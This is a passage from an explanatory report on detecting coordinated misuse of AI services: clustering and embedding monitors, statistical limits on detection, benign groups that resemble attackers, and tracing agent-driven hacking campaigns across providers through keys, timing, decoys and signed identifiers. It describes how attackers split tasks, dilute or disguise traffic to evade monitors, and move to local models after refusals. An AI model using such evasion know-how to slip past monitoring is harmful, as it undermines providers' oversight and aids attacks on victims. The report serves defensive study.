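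Attacks are probably much rarer than this. If the million harmless conversations were mixed with only ten campaigns, the clustering monitor would detect six or seven of them at the lower setting and still refuse 14,700 harmless conversations, more than 2,200 for each campaign detected. Even this assumes that the monitor would work as well as it did at 100 to 1.

Professional security testers send requests that look like pieces of an attack, so the monitor would probably refuse these more often than requests for help with a letter. According to the second monitor's instructions in Brown and colleagues' test, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. A single false-alarm rate depends on which harmless conversations the researchers chose. Azarafrooz reports false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic separately from those on harmless traffic designed to resemble an attack, which makes it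 easier to see who would be affected.

### Reviewing cases instead of refusing them

When its monitor flags a request, a provider can let the conversation continue and ask a person to review it instead of refusing. An honest customer flagged by mistake then loses nothing unless the reviewer also makes a mistake, though someone at the company may read the conversation.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, checking 14,700 false alarms takes 1,225 hours, or about 31 working weeks. Reviewing clusters instead would reduce this to 184 hours if each flagged cluster contained 20 of these conversations and took 15 minutes to review. Reviewers can also check whether the accounts share payment details or network addresses, which are not in the text that the clustering monitor compares. Pramod and colleagues treat staff time as a budget and set the alarm limit to fit it. In their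 own tests, they allow up to 10 per cent false positives, which would be 100,000 alarms per million harmless conversations.

Whether a provider can safely wait depends on the attack. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude ran for at least 45 days by Anthropic's first count, so a day's delay would have let through roughly one forty-fifth of the answers in that count. The espionage group GTG-1002 sent several requests per second at its peak. If it sustained three per second, an hour's review would allow another 10,800 requests.

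A provider could combine the two approaches by refusing the clearest cases and sending the doubtful ones to reviewers. Suppose it automatically refuses what the clustering monitor flags at the 1.47 per cent setting and reviews whatever else the monitor flags at the 4.30 per cent setting. If the looser setting flags everything the stricter one does, reviewers would receive about 28,300 harmless conversations per million and could find up to 192 more of the 1,000 campaigns, though later than automatic refusal would. The provider could also slow down the doubtful accounts or limit their tools until a reviewer has decided.

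If reviewers won't see a case for several hours, the provider can regroup all the day's records overnight instead of grouping requests as they arrive. Brown and colleagues cite Clio, a system described in 2024 that groups conversations this way, but reject periodic regrouping as too slow and expensive for live traffic. According to Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, Clio can reveal coordinated abuse, but its developers published no measurements of how well it does so.

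### Detection without a second model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe a monitor that needs neither a language model to judge requests nor information about accounts. They argue that ordinary embeddings often fail to link the pieces of an attack because the pieces can be about different subjects. They therefore trained an embedding model to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even when their wording and subjects differed.

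The training examples included each complete harmful request along with its pieces, which gave otherwise unrelated pieces a common point of reference. The researchers used harmless requests only to train the model to place harmful ones far from them. If they had also trained the model to group related harmless requests together, some of those groups might have ended up close to the harmful requests.

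TwinGate first uses an ordinary embedding to check whether a new request is nearly identical to an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it refuses the request if the specially trained embedding places it close enough to any earlier one. TwinGate compares each request with all the stored ones instead of with cluster centres, and relies on four powerful graphics processors to do this quickly. The comparison can run while the main model is still reading the request, so users should notice little delay.

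The first piece of an attack gets through unless it resembles something already stored. In one test, TwinGate's first refusal came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker received an average of between one and two answers before being refused. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one lowered the detection rate from 77 to 73 per cent, and requiring three lowered it to 51 per cent.

The researchers set aside a tenth of the dataset's 3.62 million requests for testing. On these, TwinGate detected more than 76 per cent of divided tasks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 per cent. This rate is not directly comparable with the clustering monitor's 1.47 per cent, which is per conversation rather than per request. If a conversation has ten requests, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, about 2 per cent of conversations would contain a wrong refusal.

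TwinGate's test also used a different kind of attack, with harmful questions instead of agents carrying out a hacking exercise. None of the test tasks had appeared in training, but the same three models had divided the tasks in both sets, so the test doesn't show how well TwinGate would recognise pieces produced by another model. A later study by Sun and colleagues, which had the same lead researcher as TwinGate, tested TwinGate and an adaptation of the clustering monitor on synthetic programming tasks. Neither stopped any attacks under strict limits on wrongly refused requests.

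## When do coordinated attackers look like ordinary users?

A monitor can miss an attack because it is poorly designed, or because attackers and ordinary users leave nearly the same records. A better design helps in the first case, but it can't detect differences that aren't in the records.

### The best that any detector can do

Tavakkoli and colleagues state this limit for a website that sees only its visitors' requests. Suppose a stream of requests is equally likely to come from attackers or from harmless visitors, and a detector has to decide which. Its accuracy cannot exceed

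½ × (1 + TV).

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much attack traffic differs from harmless traffic, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each observation the detector might make has a probability under attack traffic and a probability under harmless traffic, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two.

For example, suppose a website has three pages and the detector sees a single request:

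| Page | Harmless visitors | Attackers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Search page | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Staff directory | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 0.2, so TV is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55 per cent. A detector achieves this by guessing "attacker" for the staff directory, "harmless" for the home page, and either answer for the search page. When TV is 0, no detector can do better than tossing a coin.

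Total variation distance (TV) also limits the detection rate, which can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases can catch at most 11 per cent of attacks.

TV depends on how much the detector observes. If one visitor sends 100 independent requests in the proportions above, the best possible accuracy rises to about 90 per cent. Recording more kinds of data can also help. Attackers whose requests perfectly match ordinary users' may still share a payment card, which could reveal them to a detector that also records payments. Tavakkoli and colleagues conclude that if nothing in the traffic differs, the website has to ask visitors for more proof that they need access, reveal less in its answers, or accept that some information will leak.

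### Attacks of a new type

To calculate TV for a real website, its owner would need a full description of the attackers' traffic, including attacks nobody has seen yet. Tavakkoli and colleagues instead measured how well detectors work on simulated traffic. Their test, SwarmReconGuard, imitates a local government's website that reveals small pieces of information about support tickets, permits and its own software. A group of attackers divides the work of mapping the site, with each identity sending only three requests.

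The researchers simulated four kinds of harmless behaviour, such as crowding onto popular pages or browsing widely, and seven kinds of attack, in groups of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 identities. They ran each combination of behaviour and group size ten times, for a total of 440 runs and 3,666,300 requests. They trained the detectors on harmless traffic and two of the attack types, leaving the other five out of training. They then set the alarm limits using 299 separate streams of harmless traffic.

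| Detector | Known attack types detected (80 runs) | New attack types detected (200 runs) | False alarms (160 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Hand-weighted score | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.625% |
| Cumulative sum | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Cumulative sum of combined scores | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The likelihood-ratio detector calculates how probable the traffic would be if it came from a known type of attack, and how probable if it came from harmless visitors. It raises an alarm when the first probability is much larger. This works very well for familiar attacks, but the traffic from a new attack may be improbable in both cases. The five new types of attack had the same goal as the known ones but used different timing, a different mix of requests or a different share of attackers among the visitors.

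The cumulative-sum tests, which add up weak evidence over time, did worse on familiar attacks and better on new ones, but they still missed nearly four in five of the new attacks. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags nearly 2 per cent of harmless runs could still flag none in a sample of 160.

Larger groups were not always easier to detect. The basic cumulative-sum test caught 53 per cent of attacks by 100 identities, 34 per cent of those by 1,000 and 57 per cent of those by 10,000. The version with combined scores caught none of the attacks by 10 or 100 identities, 31 per cent of those by 1,000 and 86 per cent (60 of 70) of those by 10,000. Only 20 of those 70 attacks were of known types, so it must have caught at least 40 of the 50 new ones. Almost all the attacks of new types that it caught therefore came from the largest groups.

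Tavakkoli and colleagues' graph measures of how visitors divide up the site did not help. Removing them from one combined detector raised its detection rate from 8.2 to 28.9 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 0.625 per cent. A likely reason is that harmless visitors who browse widely also cover the site between them. This result isn't evidence against graphs of resources that agents had no reason to share, such as the message board OpenAI's agents used.

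The simulated visitors were scripts, not language models, and they visited one invented website. The researchers also told the detectors where each stream of traffic began and ended, which a real website's owner would have to work out. Agents that change their behaviour in response to the website might be harder to detect than the scripts.

### Harmless groups that act together

Real users often behave alike for innocent reasons. For example, students ask about the same homework, and a company's employees use the same template. This benign coordination can look very much like a coordinated attack.

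Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, measured how often a detector confuses influence campaigns with harmless groups. They collected the tweets of ten campaigns that Twitter had linked to states, and of four harmless groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers, and a random set of users. For each campaign and group, they counted the accounts that retweeted one another, or posted the same text, link or hashtag within a minute. They then trained a classifier on these counts to separate the campaigns from the harmless groups.

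The classifier recognised later activity by campaigns it had already learnt about, and 98.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. On campaigns it had not seen, it still detected 88 per cent of the activity, but only 60 per cent of its alarms were correct when campaigns made up a quarter of the cases, and only 28 per cent when they made up a tenth. The 60 and 28 per cent figures both imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless cases.

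Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days when the classifier most often mistook a harmless group for a campaign. On two of them, members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address or to the president's declaration of a national emergency. On another, members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no event behind the other seven, so ignoring alarms on days with big news would have removed only some of the errors.

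Detectors for AI services face the same difficulty. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe a test for attempts to copy a model through its answers. It turns 1,500 incoming requests into embeddings and compares them with a batch of earlier, harmless ones. The measure of difference is

similarity within the new batch + similarity within the old batch − 2 × similarity between the batches,

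where each similarity is an average over pairs of requests. If these averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.38, the result is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.76 = 0.14. If both batches contain the same mix of requests, the result is close to zero.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 0.3 per cent of harmless batches raised an alarm. The test detected every batch that came entirely from attackers, 93.7 per cent of batches in which attackers sent a tenth of the requests, and 59 per cent when they sent a twentieth. But the researchers set the alarm limit and measured false alarms on requests from the same collections, many of them standard datasets such as film reviews. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied the test to real ChatGPT conversations from successive weeks. With the limit set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6 per cent. People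 ask about different subjects from week to week, and a random split of a fixed dataset doesn't reproduce that change.

### Standing out from the most distinctive harmless group

Khilar asks what a provider could still learn if attackers removed every link between their accounts except the requests themselves. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its data comes from consumer chat, not from the business software that sends much of a provider's traffic. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and reports that 74 failed. This openness is reassuring, though no outsider recorded when the predictions were made.

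The paper's central claim is that a campaign must stand out more than the most distinctive harmless group to be detected. A monitor that searches for unusual groups of accounts will find one every week, even without an attack. Suppose it scores each group by how unusual it is. In 95 of 100 harmless weeks, the highest score is below 3. In four weeks it is between 3 and 4, and in one week, when a large class has the same assignment, it is above 4. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of weeks, the provider has to set the alarm threshold at 4. A campaign that scores 3.5 then goes unnoticed, even though it would be the most distinctive group in almost any week.

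Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on harmless traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen an attack. It can also change over time. In the weeks Khilar used to design the detectors, harmless accounts were only 1.14 times as coordinated as they were after Khilar shuffled their requests at random. In later weeks on the same service, the ratio was 2.22.

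More harmless groups could also raise the score limit for an alarm. If a service has ten such groups a week and can accept a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks, the limit must be high enough that only about one harmless group in 1,000 scores above it. This calculation assumes that the groups' scores are independent. For one of Khilar's detectors, the limit did not rise as the number of accounts grew.

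### Searching chat logs for a hidden group

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each network address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then tested them once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 attacking accounts replaced harmless ones. Each attacking account was as active as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 requests a week.

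Khilar's most robust detector works in three steps:

1. It turns each account's requests into embeddings and works out how the account's topics differ from those of all users in the previous four weeks.
2. It looks for accounts whose topics differ in the same direction, however large or small the difference is.
3. It scores how concentrated that group's requests are, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99 per cent of scores from earlier harmless weeks.

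An account that sends only maths questions and one that sends maths questions half the time differ from ordinary users in the same direction, so the detector can group them. A student who asks only about chemistry also differs strongly from other users, but there may be no other accounts that differ in the same way. An earlier version of the detector gave more weight to accounts that differed strongly, so such a student could make the real group harder to detect.

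The table shows how often each version raised an alarm in the 17 later weeks.

| What the accounts sent | Direction only | More weight to strong differences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a maths dataset | 100% | 86% |
| The same questions, diluted with ordinary requests | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' requests, selected to be hard to detect | 4% | 0% |
| Random requests from real users | 0% | 0% |
| Standard maths questions from ten harmless accounts testing a model | 100% | 87% |
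| Ordinary traffic only | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Both versions of the detector flagged harmless customers testing a model as often as they flagged attackers copying one. Khilar concludes that the detectors pick out groups of accounts that share an unusual subject, whether or not they are copying a model. A person therefore has to review each alarm before the provider acts on it.

Seventeen weeks are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent precisely. The direction-only version raised no false alarms in 960 samples of harmless traffic from the 24 earlier weeks, but samples from the same week resemble one another. Khilar calculates that the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent, because at that rate there would be no alarm in 24 weeks about one time in 20.

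Both versions, like Helm and colleagues' moving control chart, have trouble detecting a campaign that grows gradually. Gradual growth cut the detection rate from 98 to 32 per cent for the direction-only version and from 80 to 2 per cent for the other. Liu and colleagues found that their test raised an alarm on 62.7 per cent of truly harmless batches when attackers had sent 5 per cent of the supposedly harmless reference requests. Khilar advises providers to keep an old, fixed record of harmless traffic alongside the recent one.

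### A few attackers among many accounts

The attackers made up between 14 and 50 per cent of the accounts in these tests. Fifty attackers among 100,000 customers would make up only 0.05 per cent. When attackers were at most 2.5 per cent of accounts, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and caught most campaigns.

To study larger populations, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks and added the same 50 attackers each time. The alarm limits in this experiment came from the traffic being tested, so a real provider could not have set them in advance. The results are for the version that gives more weight to strong differences.

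| Accounts | Share of attackers | Campaigns detected | Detected if the monitor knows which accounts to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The attackers' requests were just as distinctive in the largest population as in the smallest, but the detector picked out the wrong accounts.

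A more elaborate detector examined up to 20 candidate groups instead of one. With limits set in hindsight, it found 93 to 100 per cent of undiluted campaigns among as many as 10,000 accounts. With limits set from past data, as a provider would have to set them, its false-alarm rate was at least 5 per cent, and it caught only 3 to 10 per cent of diluted campaigns. Combining accounts from different weeks probably made the task easier than in practice, because it broke up harmless groups that were active in the same week.

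### When a harmless group matches the attackers

Khilar also derives a limit for when a harmless group behaves exactly like the attackers. Suppose such a group appears in 20 per cent of harmless weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks.

Out of 1,000 harmless weeks, 200 contain the matching group, and the provider can tolerate ten false alarms. Detection is best when all ten fall in those 200 weeks, so that the monitor raises an alarm in 10 / 200 = 5 per cent of them. A week with a real campaign looks exactly the same as these weeks, so the monitor detects at most 5 per cent of campaigns.

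If a group of ordinary users whose records match the attackers' appears in a share *π* of harmless weeks, a detector with false-alarm rate *α* can have a detection rate of at most *α*/*π*.

| Harmless weeks with a matching group | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% or fewer | 100% |

If a group of ordinary users that looks like the attackers appears in 20 per cent of harmless weeks, the provider would have to accept false alarms in 16 per cent of harmless weeks to catch 80 per cent of campaigns.

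A test with equal numbers of attacked and harmless weeks could hide this problem. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it sees such a group catches every campaign and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless weeks. Its accuracy on that test is (100 + 80) / 2 = 90 per cent, which sounds good, but a provider could hardly act on its alarms if real campaigns were rare.

The bound assumes that the harmless group matches the campaign exactly and appears independently of everything else in the week. A company that forwards real customers' requests to a rival's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, probably comes closest to an exact match. But a forwarding account might mix several customers' conversations or receive only the more valuable requests, and either would leave a detectable difference. Khilar did not simulate forwarding and calls it the most important experiment still to run. The bound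 also covers only the data the monitor uses. Two groups that send identical requests may still differ in payment details or network addresses.

### Small differences add up over time

Unless the match is exact, a provider can collect more evidence by watching for longer. Khilar uses a standard result from statistics, which says that the best test needs on average about

ln(1/*α*) / *D*

observations to detect an attack, where *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm and *D* is the average evidence from one observation. To find *D*, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each observation is under attack than under harmless use, and average these logarithms over the attackers' traffic.

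On the website with three pages, attackers request the home page 40 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the staff directory 30 per cent of the time instead of 20. The search page provides no evidence, so

*D* = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.032.

For a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the test needs about 140 requests, using ln(100) ≈ 4.6. If the attackers moved halfway towards the harmless pattern, *D* would fall to about 0.0084 and the test would need about 550 requests. The move would therefore make detection take roughly four times as many requests, but wouldn't prevent it.

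The formula assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch and that harmless behaviour stays the same. Khilar's practical version makes weaker assumptions but is slower. It adds up evidence one week at a time and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. It took about three weeks to flag even an undisguised campaign. A separate weekly alarm flagged the same campaign in the first week, but it also raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign. Khilar did not test the slower method with the direction-only detector.

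Three weeks may be soon enough to catch a rival copying a model, but not to stop a break-in.

### What imitation costs the attacker

Attackers who imitate ordinary users may have to send requests that are little use to them. To measure how much less they gain, Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 answers from an undisguised campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Training on answers from campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points, 42 per cent of that gain. Diluted campaigns improved the score about as much as undisguised ones half the size.

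Detection delays also matter because, at the rate of requests in Khilar's tests, an undisguised campaign had gained 8.8 points after one week and 12.7 after three.

These results come from a small experiment. The gain of 4.4 points is about 18 of 400 problems, and Khilar trained each version only twice. The answers came from datasets and old chat logs, not from the model under attack. Mixing in ordinary requests also made no measurable difference when the small model already had most of the skill, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did. It gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths requests. Khilar used another small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to write requests that sounded like real users, and a classifier recognised most of them. The much stronger models available in 2026 might write more convincing requests, and a company that forwards its customers' requests doesn't need to write any.

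Liu and colleagues also found that disguising the traffic made the attackers' copy of the model less accurate. They tested two disguised versions of one campaign, in which attackers sent a twentieth of the traffic. The detection rate fell from 84 per cent to 70 per cent with one disguise and 78 per cent with the other. The copy's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 76.4 to about 67 per cent. Since guessing would be right about half the time, the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. When attackers sent a tenth of the traffic or more, the disguises did not help them evade detection.

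Neither study measured how much imitating ordinary users hinders a hacking campaign, where a few useful answers may be enough. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence from their clustering monitor and complete part of the work.

### Starting from a few known accounts

Comparing requests works much better when the provider already knows some of the attackers, for example because they used the same payment card. Khilar gave the direction-based method 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts (30 per cent), then added the 50 accounts whose topics differed from ordinary users' in the way most like those 15. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the attackers in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the monitor had performed poorly without this information.

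The test was easier than a real investigation would usually be, because Khilar knew how many attackers to look for. If the 50 added accounts were all new, at least 15 of them must have been harmless, since only 35 attackers remained to find. The provider would therefore have to check each account before banning it.

An alarm could also give investigators their first few accounts. In Khilar's earlier weeks, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts in a correctly flagged group were attackers, but the group contained only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign. Investigators could check those accounts for shared payment details or equipment, then use any matches to look for the rest.

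Khilar also simulated a more active method, in which a provider slows down the suspected accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are chosen at random, ordinary changes in traffic should coincide with them only by chance. The test detected every campaign that moved its work this way, as long as some of the campaign's accounts were not already under suspicion. But it took 12 weeks and slowed down some innocent customers. It also raised an alarm in 82 to 98 per cent of runs with a harmless team whose software switched to another account when one became slow.

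## How can an attack be followed across several companies and platforms?

When an attacker uses models from several companies, each company holds only part of the record and cannot tell from its own logs how large the operation is. The fullest accounts so far come from servers that some attackers mistakenly left open to the internet.

### Operations that used several models

In November 2026 Google's security analysts described exploit_agent, a program they had found on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security, it consisted of several agents connected to commercial models and to models running locally. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw, without needing a person to approve the steps. Two months earlier, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully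 autonomous process of this kind (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026).

Google doesn't say which model did which job. If one provider's model only compared the two versions of the code, that provider's records would show something programmers do every day. A provider whose model wrote the attack would have seen more suspicious requests, though security testers send similar ones. The local models would have left no records with any provider.

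The server held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and a configuration file with comments in Russian. One comment described the language model keys as being for "auto-exploitation". A provider can trace a key to an account, so a file like this could let several companies each find their own records of an attack. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google doesn't name the operator, count the victims or establish that exploit_agent's attacks produced the stolen data.

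The security company Acronis found a similar server with more than 90,000 files and about 9 gigabytes of logs, along with chat histories. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, one operator, whom Acronis believes to be Taiwanese, had used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis calls the operation BOSSAI. Some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and others carried out attacks.

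BOSSAI's operator coordinated its agents by assigning them tasks through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). The agents did not communicate with one another, so there was no message board to discover. Reusable instructions carried details about targets from one campaign to the next.

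Commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. The operator then turned to open-weight models running locally, which were less capable and made many mistakes. A commercial provider could have seen a customer build software to manage agents and then make a series of requests that its models refused. It would not have been able to tell whether the customer then gave up or took the work elsewhere.

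Other attackers did not need the commercial model for the attack itself. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an exposed server belonging to an operation called Bissa scanner, which had carried out more than 900 successful break-ins. The researchers who studied it think Claude helped the operator understand and repair the software, while separate tools did the scanning and attacking. Anthropic's records might therefore have shown mostly ordinary programming, although the code itself could have revealed its purpose.

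Sometimes one company can see the use of several models. In November 2025 an intruder broke into a company's account with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and called nine models from five developers through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers many developers' models. According to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), the intruder first checked that the customer had switched off logging of model calls. The account details would have led each developer to the victim.

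Investigators can't count on finding an attacker's files on an open server. The security company Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed control panels for ARTEX, a program that runs groups of hacking agents. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that Censys found only 32 open file directories on those machines, about one for every 46. Operators who kept their control panels hidden would not appear in the count.

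### What could connect the records

To connect records held by two companies, an investigator needs something that appears in both.

| Clue | Who may have it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Providers, targets and cloud hosts | Attackers change addresses or work from a victim's machines |
| Payment details | Providers, resellers and cloud hosts | If the attacker stole the access, they belong to the victim |
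| Access key | The company that issued it and anyone who receives it | Thieves resell keys, so several groups may use the same one |
| Target | The target, and a provider if a request names it | Unrelated attackers may choose the same target |
| Timing | Any company with accurate clocks | Busy accounts match by chance |
| Agent identifier | Services that ask for one | Attackers can omit, forge or steal it |

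Network addresses are the easiest to compare but also easy to change. In one theft in the second quarter of 2026, agents changed their addresses automatically and collected thousands of passwords and keys in less than six hours. They worked from a victim's cloud account, so other targets saw traffic from a legitimate company. Comparing addresses would have led investigators to that company first, and they would have needed its logs to trace the attack further.

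A long random key is much more distinctive than an address at a cloud host with thousands of customers. If a company reports a key stolen and a provider then sees a stranger use it, the provider has good evidence of theft, but the stranger may have bought the key from the thief. A shared target is weaker evidence of a link, because different attackers may break into the same machines. The exploit_agent server held scripts for removing hidden access that other attackers had left behind, so its operator evidently expected to find rivals on the machines it attacked.

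Timing can connect a provider's records to a target's even if the two sets share no address or key. Suppose a bank records 20 steps of an attack, and the attacker's agent took each step within two seconds of receiving an answer from a model. The provider can look for accounts that received an answer in the two seconds before each step. An ordinary account that receives answers in 1 per cent of two-second periods has practically no chance of matching all 20.

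Suppose the attacker divides the steps equally among four providers. The attacker's account at each provider then matches only five of the 20 steps. An ordinary account has about a 1.4 in a million chance of matching at least five, so a provider with a million ordinary accounts can expect one or two innocent accounts to match that many. If the bank records 40 steps, ten through each provider, the chance of an innocent account matching at least ten falls below 1 in 100 billion.

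Automated accounts make this matching harder. An account that receives answers in half of all two-second periods would match at least five of 20 steps by chance more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can also add random delays. The providers cannot do this matching unless the bank gives them the times. A proposed exchange for agent threats might handle that request.

### Decoys and the ARTEX campaigns

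A decoy system, or honeypot, is a fake target set up to record attackers. Ordinary users have little reason to visit one, so investigators are much less likely to mistake harmless groups for attackers there than in a provider's usage records. A decoy can also give investigators their first few known attacking accounts or machines.

A decoy key can expose a thief who tries to use it on another company's system. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoys containing fake AWS keys that raised an alarm when anyone tried to use them. Over six days, machines at Google Cloud took 53 keys and tried to use them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft. On 3 September 2026, the attempt came from a machine that had never visited any of the decoys. The key linked the theft to the attempted use, a connection that comparing network addresses would have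 missed.

ARTEX led to the use of another kind of decoy. It is an open-source program, meant for authorised security testing, that turns a plain-language instruction into tasks for several agents. Its developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies remained available.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the bureau said ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators had examined. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when attackers described the work as a security test.

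Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike found that one group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI's alert is a useful summary, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings. It draws on 11 existing reports and describes no new incidents, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

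Amazon published its own findings on the same day. Its MadPot network of tens of thousands of decoy sensors records nearly two billion interactions a day. Between 3 October and 5 November, sensors imitating services that give access to language models received requests from ARTEX agents.

The requests contained the agents' instructions and a history of their work, because a language model doesn't remember earlier requests by itself and an agent's software usually sends it this material each time. An agent that mistakes a decoy for a real model service sends the material to the decoy's owner. Amazon could therefore read instructions that would normally have gone to a model provider, along with the names of targets belonging to many other organisations.

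In the largest campaign, agents searched for exposed AI applications, stole their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. Models billed to the stolen keys then carried out more searches. The operators told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, to prefer companies' sites to personal projects and to grade each key by what it gave access to. The agents also had to send all outgoing traffic through proxies, which hide its origin. A second campaign used live deepfakes to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

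Amazon found hundreds of targets in the agents' records and notified customers who might be affected. But the targets were not necessarily compromised, and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that Amazon could not verify the agents' claims of success on systems it did not monitor. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China.

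These decoys caught operators who wanted to use other people's models. An operator who pays for a model, or runs one locally, has no reason to send instructions to an unknown server. Now that Amazon has published its findings, operators may test a suspected decoy with harmless requests before sending it their plans.

Investigators still have work to do after a decoy succeeds. In the summer of 2026, a decoy run by Symantec, another security company, received an attack agent's full instructions, including definitions of about 74 tools. The next day, a request from a different address asked the supposed model to decode a command that would install cryptocurrency-mining software. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were simple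 searches for open models and exposed files, or attempts to use stolen keys.

Not everyone who steals access to a model is running agents. In 2024, researchers at Permiso deliberately leaked a key and later recorded more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Nearly all were for sexual role-play and probably came from the customers of a chatbot service, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*.

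### Identifiers and activity logs

Keys and timing can connect records, but neither is designed to do so. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers for that purpose. A service could also use an identifier to find information about the agent's model. The company running the agent would keep a log of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, with more detail for riskier uses.

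Suppose an agent with the identifier A17 tries stolen passwords at a bank, and B42 tries them at an online shop. The bank and the shop save the identifiers and report them to the company that issued both. That company finds that both agents belong to the same customer, then checks the agents' logs for instructions, results and other targets. Neither the bank nor the shop could have connected the agents alone, because each saw only one of them.

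Chan and colleagues developed the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They distinguish identifying an agent from binding its actions to a legally responsible person or company. Even a reliable identifier is of limited use if nobody knows who is responsible for the agent. They also discuss separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a service could treat it differently from people's, and systems for reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions. Privacy is one consideration in deciding how much of an agent's identity each service should see.

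These proposals describe how tracing could work but don't measure how many attacks it would catch. They also depend on complete chains of records. If A17 starts three more agents, each needs an identifier that links it to A17, or the investigation may end at one that has no information about the plan.

### Signing an agent's requests

Software that visits a website usually sends its name in a line of text called the user agent, but this name can be false. The thief that hrbrmstr observed used between 43 and 473 false user agents in each run. Some imitated crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, and others imitated old browsers. Each request appeared to come from a different kind of visitor, so limiting each visitor's activity would have had little effect.

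Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces this unsupported claim with a cryptographic signature:

1. The company running an agent creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the website and expires after a set time.
3. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature.

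Someone who copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. Copying a signed request doesn't help much either, because the signature is valid only for one website and a limited time.

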